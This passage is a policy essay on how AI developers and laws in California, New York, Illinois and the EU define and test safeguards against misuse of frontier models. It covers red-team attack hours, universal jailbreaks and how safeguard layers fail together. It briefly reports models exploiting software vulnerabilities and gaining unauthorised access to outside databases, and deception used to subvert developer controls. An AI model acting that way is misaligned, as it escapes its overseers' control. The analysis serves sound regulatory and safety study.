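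Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the most dangerous biology questions is itself hazardous. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers show such material to approved reviewers in confidence. Under their proposal, a developer that can't do this could still describe the result, but couldn't use it as proof that a model is safe to release. Totals such as the number of hours testers spent give an attacker little help, so there is much less reason to withhold them.

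### How developers define "enough"

Most safety frameworks set thresholds for the model, not for its safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's lower biological threshold, which a model crosses if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. A developer whose model crosses such a threshold needs strong safeguards, but the threshold doesn't specify how strong they have to be.

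Capability thresholds leave much to judgement. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed one. The policy's upper threshold concerns novel weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that many models already provide significant help with these if the wording is taken "at face value". Anthropic nevertheless judged that Claude Opus 4.8 does not cross this threshold. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic requires more help than the word "significant" suggests.

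*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria call for paired thresholds, one for the danger and one for the control. For example, a framework might state that if a model doubles novices' success rate, its safeguards must withstand 2,000 hours of expert attack. The developer should then use risk modelling to show that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit, and should stop development or deployment if it can't meet that threshold.

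None of the companies came close to this, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. All of the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's framework lists assessments of safeguard efficacy, but only as possibilities, so the company could skip any of them without breaking its own rules. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

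These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The assessors also describe the scoring as partly subjective. Frameworks change quickly, so some of the details will be out of date. The assessment is still good evidence on the narrower question of whether an outsider could use a framework to tell if safeguards are sufficient, because that depends only on the written commitment.

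Some companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. This makes some sense, because an attacker whom one model refuses may use another. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself answered 379 of the 398 harmful prompts, although the most permissive models tend to be less capable. But if each company is allowed to be as lax as its competitors, the standard can fall without anyone violating it. The American limits on Salmonella in raw meat had a milder version of this weakness, because the government set them at the industry's average.

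Some safeguard criteria are numerical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a refusal rate of at least 80% on each of two sets of harmful questions. Anyone with the questions can check whether a model meets this threshold. But a model that answers one harmful question in five would pass, and a refusal rate alone does not show how much risk remains.

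Safeguard tests need a threshold, because without one a developer decides what counts as sufficient only after it has seen the results and knows what a delay would cost. Developers can fairly object that a fixed number would soon become a target, as the emissions test did for engine makers, and that the science is too young to choose one. These are good reasons to revise the threshold often and to use more than one measure.

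### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, delaying some launches. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

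That explanation gives no measure, such as a block rate, a false-positive rate or a number of expert hours, and no threshold for ending the pause. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them".

Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and this delay received more attention than the release pause. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei described the training delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

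A company gives better evidence of a working internal standard by holding back products it could sell than by saying it has one. Anthropic evidently has some test that a model's safeguards can fail. But when it resumes releases, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the standard was lowered. The word "standard" is as open to interpretation here as "adequate" was in the New Zealand and English building rules, except that here the company selling the product decides what it means.

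Government officials have lacked an agreed measure of how well safeguards work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, people in government feared that users could get around the safeguards. They improvised and passed on their concerns through informal channels. With an agreed measure, they could have asked how the safeguards scored on it.

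### The UK institute's approach

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes a five-step method. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans to reassess them regularly. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally lets outsiders criticise its reasoning. The institute distinguishes safeguards within the system, safeguards on access to it, and "maintenance" safeguards that keep the others effective as attackers learn.

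These steps are management-based. They would expose a developer that had never said what its safeguards were for, but a developer could follow all five and still accept a weak result. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this gap. It covers what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk, using the example by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute. The example is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that English law now requires for tall residential buildings.

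The measure they choose is time. An attacker willing to spend three months on a project may give up if safeguards stretch it to a year. They express the yearly risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average harm from a success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. Experts estimate most of these quantities. The tests of the safeguards determine how far *p*(*t*) shifts. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

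*p*(with safeguards, at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, at *r*/*Q* days).

Suppose a project needs 200 answers at five a day, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days. After 100 days, the attacker has the same chance of success she would have had after 40 days with an unprotected model. If half of all attackers would persist for 40 days but only a tenth would persist for 100, the safeguards have cut the number who persist long enough to reach that chance by four-fifths. The developer also runs the calculation for a world without the model, and counts only the difference as risk the model adds.

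The evaluation can also include account bans, which would otherwise keep interrupting the red team. The testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds a time penalty to their score. A second team, whose only job is to obtain new accounts, establishes how large the penalty should be.

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, which is false once a universal jailbreak spreads, so Clymer and colleagues simulate that case separately. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit after the safeguards collapsed, because an attacker still needed time to carry out the project. A developer that strengthens its safeguards or restricts access within one month would act soon enough. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, and the main model assumes that a novice gains little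 from asking more questions per day. If either assumption is wrong, the developer has less time. Clymer and colleagues say that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

It is mainly useful for making disagreements specific. A critic can dispute the assumed number of attempts or the patience of attackers and see how much the answer changes. Someone else still has to choose the limit on risk.

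### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses assumed numbers to show how such a limit could become a requirement for safeguards. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to get help with a biological weapon from a particular model, and that all of them would get it without safeguards. Suppose also that society tolerates one person getting this help per decade, or 0.1 a year, whether or not they carry out an attack. The safeguards may then fail in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. This is a thousandfold reduction in the number of people who get help, which a food microbiologist would call a 3-log reduction.

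Three layers of safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) only if getting past one layer makes it no easier to get past the next.

| Assumption | Share of attempts that succeed | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| The three layers fail independently | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| An attacker who passes the first layer has a 50% chance at each of the other two | 2.5% | 2.5 |
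| Whatever defeats the first layer defeats all three | 10% | 10 |
| The layers fail independently, but for 30 days a year a shared method defeats them all | 8.3% | 8.3 |

In the second row, each layer still stops 90% of the attempts that reach it first but only half of those that another layer has missed, and the total is 25 times the tolerated number. Layers are likely to miss some of the same attempts. Most models in *BioTIER* failed to block the same theme, which suggests that even models from separate companies share blind spots. A model and a filter that one company trained on the same definition of harm probably share more.

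The last row assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that anyone who starts while the shared method works gets everything she needs. The second assumption is pessimistic if a project requires months of questions. Under these assumptions, a shared method could work for less than nine hours a year if the safeguards were to meet the standard, even if they were perfect the rest of the time. Finding and closing gaps quickly can therefore matter more than another tenfold improvement in a filter.

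This is hard to see from experience when failures are rare. If a shared method appears in only one year out of ten and lasts 30 days, the average is still about 0.9 successes a year, nine times the limit, but the developer's records would look excellent in the other nine years.

To show directly that no more than 1 misuse attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a developer would need to run about 3,000 independent test campaigns without a success. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt as serious only if it takes more than two weeks, so this would take one person at least 115 years. Showing that a single layer of safeguards stops 90% of attempts takes only about 30 campaigns, or 90 for three layers. Three such layers would together let through 1 attempt in 1,000, but only if they fail independently, and testing them separately can't show whether they do. Testers have to attack the whole system and record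 which layers fail together.

### Seven recommendations for a common standard

GovAI makes seven recommendations that would bring developers' reports closer to something others can compare.

| Recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates | Private test sets are not comparable, and an average can hide one weak category |
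| Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do | A block rate does not show how a system withstands a skilled attacker |
| Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model | The same model may have different protections on different platforms |
| Specify how requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful within one capability tier | One tier can include models that differ greatly in danger |
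| Report how the developer reassesses its safeguards after new findings | Test results can go out of date within weeks |
| Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more capable in science | Strict filters block legitimate work |
| Add other oversight wherever trusted users face looser restrictions | Someone may misuse or steal a trusted account |

Developers could adopt most of these now. The third would have helped in the English cladding cases, where manufacturers treated a pass for one wall containing their insulation as a pass for the insulation itself. The fourth is the most demanding because it requires a developer to commit to stronger safeguards for a model it hasn't built yet.

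The recommendations mostly concern what to report. They would let a reader see that one company's safeguards take ten times as much effort to defeat as another's, but not whether either company's safeguards are sufficient. GovAI makes the same point, and adds that current evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It therefore outlines questions for evaluators to ask about every layer of safeguards, and sketches how they could combine the answers into "safeguard levels". A level would indicate whether a deployment's protections are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. The same protections might be adequate against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group.

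Such levels would give developers and governments a shared vocabulary, and would fit the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues looked for, in which a given capability requires a given safeguard level. A system's level would depend heavily on how evaluators combined the scores for its layers. If they averaged the scores, excellent account checks could offset the low score of a filter that misses an entire category of biology, much as a pipeline operator's average hid short, risky segments of pipe. If they used the lowest score, the missed category would count in full, but a developer might get little credit for a layer that compensates for another's weakness. If evaluators scored each layer separately, neither rule would distinguish a system whose layers fail independently from one whose layers all fail to the same method.

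## What AI laws in the United States and Europe require developers to show

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can use to comply with its AI Act. All four require the largest developers to write and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess severe risks and choose safeguards. None specifies how well a safeguard has to work. Lawmakers left the choice of measure and threshold to the companies, which have not yet agreed on either.

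### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, and its pre-release review of whether those safeguards are adequate.

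SB 53 comes closest to requiring a level of safety in its opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). No later section makes due care a duty, so California can't fine a company for carelessness alone. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the approach as "very light-touch".

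The statute specifies only two of the six parts of a tight standard, the harm and the consequence of failing. The harm is a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The statute sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. The company chooses the proxy measure, the threshold, the test and the pass rule.

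Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. For the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

This arrangement discourages precise promises. Suppose one developer's framework requires its safeguards to withstand 2,000 hours of expert attack, and another's requires them to be "robust". Both developers find that experts get past the safeguards in 1,500 hours, and both release their models. The Attorney General could prove that the first developer broke its framework, but would struggle to prove that the second did. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

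Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

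Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. This ban could apply to a company that, like Kingspan, used an old test result to sell a changed product, but it does not apply to a company that truthfully reports a weak safeguard.

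SB 53 is therefore mainly a management-based rule. Its reporting deadlines are prescriptive, and an inspector can check them with a calendar.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text repeats most of California's wording, including the reference to due care in the findings. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

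New York's act also creates a regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services funded by charges on large developers. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It probably couldn't require safeguards to block a given share of attacks, because the act sets no level of safety for such a rule to implement. But it might be able to make developers report block rates, false-positive rates and red-teaming hours in a common format, which would at least let outsiders compare the figures.

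Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It again requires a framework on the ten subjects, and the developer chooses the thresholds. Summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable, to make a developer's claims easier to verify. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. According to Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments, the fines match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that the framework duty and a new duty to hire an outside auditor start a year later.

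The law firm also regards the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three. For safeguards, that standard is whatever each developer has written down.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do so. Its chairs call the code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code is weaker than an accepted method because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

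Under the code, a provider must ensure that the systemic risks from its models are "acceptable". The provider sets the criteria for this, but must describe and justify them and divide each risk into tiers. It must also say which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach a higher tier than any has so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its analysis that the tiers must be measurable and defined in advance. A company therefore can't quietly relax its criteria once it knows that a finished model would fail them.

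This requirement is the main advance on the American laws. A provider that takes it seriously has to write its own outcome-based standard. But another provider could choose a much laxer standard, and both could satisfy the code if they justified their choices well enough.

The code limits this freedom by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, but that standard is relative, so it requires little if safety practices are weak across the industry. The code also allows for innovation, and its recitals state that if a provider can show equal or better safety by a more efficient method, other providers should consider adopting that method.

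Providers must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. They must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. Under Commitment 4, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also use these assessments to decide whether to proceed.

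The Commission has had the power to enforce the act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Fines this large give the AI Office bargaining power when it asks a company to justify its criteria, even though the code contains no number for the office to cite.

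### The general duties that lawmakers dropped

California and New York both came close to enacting laws that regulate results. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, describes the first as a liability law and the second as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists other requirements that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down.

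SB 1047 would also have created a board to issue guidance on preventing risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that developers would not have had to follow the guidance. The bill combined a broad duty with optional guidance, much as English building law did. Developers could have come to treat the guidance as the working definition of reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts, whose "trust but verify" approach, set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis of SB 53.

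The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), said that a large developer "shall not deploy" a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The fines were ten times those in the final version, and the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

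That version dealt explicitly with misuse. It made a developer responsible for harm caused by someone else only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures would have been a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. Evidence about safeguards would therefore have mattered a great deal. A developer could have defended itself by showing that its filters were as good as anyone knew how to make them, and the state could have responded by identifying a cheap improvement that the developer had rejected.

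The first version also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. The final version requires only summaries.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection is fair, because "unreasonable risk", like "adequate" in a building code, does not set a specific level of safety. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the duty instead of specifying a level.

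| Law or bill | Closest wording to a required level of safety | Who decides what it means | Main type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Taking due care", in the findings only | The developer | Management-based |
| RAISE Act, final version | "Taking due care", in the findings only | The developer | Management-based |
| SB 315 | None beyond describing how the developer "approaches" the risks | The developer | Management-based |
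| EU code | Risks must be "acceptable" | The developer, in advance and with reasons | Management-based |
| SB 1047, vetoed | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, in a disputed case | General duty |
| RAISE Act, first version | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, in a disputed case | General duty |

Both general duties would have applied before any harm occurred, which partly addresses the usual criticism of such rules. A state could have sued over a reckless release without waiting for an attack. But it would have had to persuade a judge that a risk was unreasonable when neither the industry nor the government had an accepted way to measure it.

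### What the first year shows

SB 53's supporters see it partly as a way to gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they act late. The evidence is supposed to ease this dilemma. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, then checks what they say about it.

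Singer and colleagues call California's SB 53 a critical first step, but after the law's first year much of the checking is still missing. They report that risks which were hypothetical when it passed have become documented concerns. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. It also has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a developer's framework should be.

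The report's contributors are well informed but not detached. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group that proposed "trust but verify", and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Because they had little incentive to find fault with the approach, their list of unfinished work is more convincing.

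The concern about incidents has a clear basis in the statute, which recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A database intrusion that injures nobody may fall outside all four.

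The failure of a misuse safeguard may also go unreported. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, thousands of people use it, and the developer fixes it three weeks later, California's SB 53 probably doesn't require a report unless a known catastrophe follows. The first version of New York's law would have covered a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, but the final version adopts California's narrower definition. Both states will therefore miss many of the kinds of precursors that pipeline investigators found more useful than rare disasters.

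The public still has few official figures. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A low count in the first annual report would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect safe models, a narrow definition of an incident or companies that failed to report.

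In Europe, no fine or withdrawal order under the Commission's new powers appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the AI Office may be pressing companies in private, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence either that companies are complying or that the AI Office is ignoring breaches.

### Federal control without published criteria

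The US federal government began to influence model releases directly in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

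*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 policy blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Unlike the state laws, this practice can keep a model off the market before anyone is hurt. It doesn't fit any of the four rule types, because the public doesn't know what result, method or plan the government requires. A developer can't design safeguards to meet an unknown threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

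Some secrecy makes sense because officials may rely on classified intelligence about attackers, and a developer that knew the exact test could tune its model to pass, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. But the Environmental Protection Agency publishes its emissions limits while keeping some of its tests unpredictable. The federal government could similarly state which harms it tests for and how much protection it expects without releasing any dangerous prompts.

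### Plans, principles or minimum standards

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too fast for uniform design rules or performance tests. A regulator can set a standard test for car brakes because all brakes do much the same job, but AI systems differ in their purpose, structure and training data, and each of these can create different problems. A simple ban may also fail. A model barred from using race as a variable, for example, may still discriminate through postcodes. Coglianese and Crum would therefore require companies to manage their own risks under constant human oversight, which they compare to keeping a dog on a leash.

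This argument is persuasive for AI as a whole, but less so for the state laws, which concern only a few catastrophic harms and a handful of companies. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons has a fairly narrow task. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for AI with narrow, well-defined tasks, such as automatic braking, though they expect such tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models. Their own approach also depends on effective oversight. As the San Bruno explosion showed, a required plan achieves little when the company's data are wrong and the auditors mostly check paperwork.

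The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with transparency, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. New York's office and Illinois's audits may reduce that dependence, but only for breaches of a developer's own promises.

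*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and co-authors, recommends that governments begin with high-level principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, and replace some of them with specific rules as knowledge grows. Rules are easier to enforce but can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve its aims. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

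The proposal depends on close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulatory capacity while the principles are still vague. New Zealand's building code had vague principles without that oversight, and officials approved leaking walls for a decade. California has a weak way to move from principles to rules. The final version of SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to update its definitions by rulemaking. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its annual review covers who and what the law applies to, not how effective safeguards should be. New York's office has more scope to learn and adjust. The EU code comes closest to the proposal, with broad commitments, a regulator that sees the full frameworks, and room for later guidance.

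Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to set binding minimum standards now. Under its blueprint, each developer would still write a framework, but a regulator would decide what makes one adequate. Developers would have to cover five areas of risk, explain why their tests are sufficient, and express their thresholds as model behaviour or test results. The group separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is good enough, and it would never let the government delegate the second check. The state laws don't include that check, so a company with a poor framework can comply with them in full.

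The main difficulty is measurement. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal to require the federal government to test models before release. She finds no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and weapons capabilities, and the proposal never defines "severe risk". These gaps would also hamper a regulator trying to write minimum standards. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving no working rules.

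The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why a direct limit on risk would be harder still. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have extensive data. Estimates of the risk from frontier models are much less reliable. A regulator could still start with requirements that are easier to measure, such as a minimum red-teaming effort or a maximum time to close a known gap, and set a limit on overall risk later.

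The blueprint would also prevent standards from falling below the level already set. This would stop companies from weakening their promises under competitive pressure, but it could lock in a standard that is a poor proxy for safety. The group would let the regulator relax technical requirements if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. To apply that exception, the regulator would need to measure that margin, which nobody can yet do well.

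### When a government may stop a release

The proposals differ most over what should happen when a developer fails the tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government's evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's June 2026 plan, modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

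Anthropic later circulated a more restrictive draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision that would override some state laws, saying its wording was not precise enough.

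The case for involving a court is strong after the events of June. A judge would make officials produce evidence, and a company could contest a decision that was mistaken or politically motivated. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants judicial review of emergency orders, and would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. But under its proposal, the orders would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. They would also supplement ordinary minimum standards, which would let a regulator act against inadequate safeguards long before an emergency.

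If a government can block a model only by proving that a catastrophe is imminent, evidence that a safeguard is weak may do little to help its case. A red team could show that ordinary users can get past a model's filters in an afternoon, and the government might still be unable to identify anyone about to use the model for an attack. Attackers may still need months to carry out a project after safeguards collapse, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues. The best time to restrict the model is during those months, when it would also be hardest to prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

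## Outside assessors and the limits of testing AI models

A regulator that can't judge a developer's safeguards can have someone else judge them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes licensing private companies to do this. The government would set the outcomes it wants, either as numbers, such as how often banks approve fraudulent transactions, or as principles, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes, and regulated companies would have to hire one.

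Under this proposal, elected governments would still decide how much risk the public should bear, but they would not need to know how to measure it. Private regulators would compete to find better ways of checking that risk. One that oversaw banks, for example, might build software that regularly samples their transactions. When they wrote this, Hadfield had a post at OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, so the idea came partly from the industry it would regulate.

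Private regulators also have a reason to be lenient, because they compete for the companies they regulate. New Zealand's private building certifiers had the same incentive. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by holding each private regulator to the required outcome. That could work for bank fraud, which happens every day, but not for rare catastrophes, because even a lax regulator's clients would probably go years without causing one. The government would have to license private regulators based on a proxy measure, such as how long skilled red-teamers need to defeat a safeguard.

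### How California dropped the outcomes

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as something close to this proposal, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how it changed between drafts. In 2025 the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan that ensured risks were acceptably mitigated. Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut.

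By July 2026 the bill had dropped certification and the legal protection, but its standards still addressed results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would have written two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already required. An "advanced safety standard" would have identified models that went well beyond the minimum, followed emerging best practice and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety and security. The commission would also have needed criteria for judging whether a model had reached and maintained a level of risk appropriate to its uses and to the severity and likelihood of harm.

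Amendments in August removed the commission and both standards from SB 813. Governor Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) sets rules for assessors instead of models.

| | July 2026 version | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | A new commission on AI standards and safety | The Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government |
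| What the state publishes | Standards for AI models | Criteria for designating assessors |
| What a designated assessor must be able to judge | Whether a model exceeds minimum requirements and achieves demonstrable outcomes | What risks a model poses, and which metrics and methods to use |
| Deadline | Commission in place by 1 July 2027 | Criteria and procedures in place by 1 January 2028 |
| Whether developers must take part | No | No |

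According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), seven senators voted against the version of SB 813 that passed the Senate in January, and none voted against the weaker final version.

The law calls designated assessors "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This improves somewhat on SB 53, under which the developer chooses how to measure its own safety, but a developer can still hire an assessor whose methods suit it. Assessors must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and on changes to their funding. The report does not have to include their findings about any model.

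The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might take part to reassure customers or to help its defence in court, where an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The July version was also voluntary and did not specify how much risk was "appropriate", but it would at least have required the commission to state publicly what counted as a safe result.

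The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. Its final text bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California after 1 January 2029 without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so it is closer to the pipeline audits than to a test of a model. The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access, which would help readers judge how much to rely on it. But the report goes to the company that hired the auditor, and the act does not require anyone to publish it.

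AB 1405 doesn't itself require any company to hire an auditor. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to have outsiders check each year whether they were following their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed this requirement. As of July, California had not yet passed a law requiring independent AI audits, according to the committee's analysis.

### Checking the plan or checking the risk

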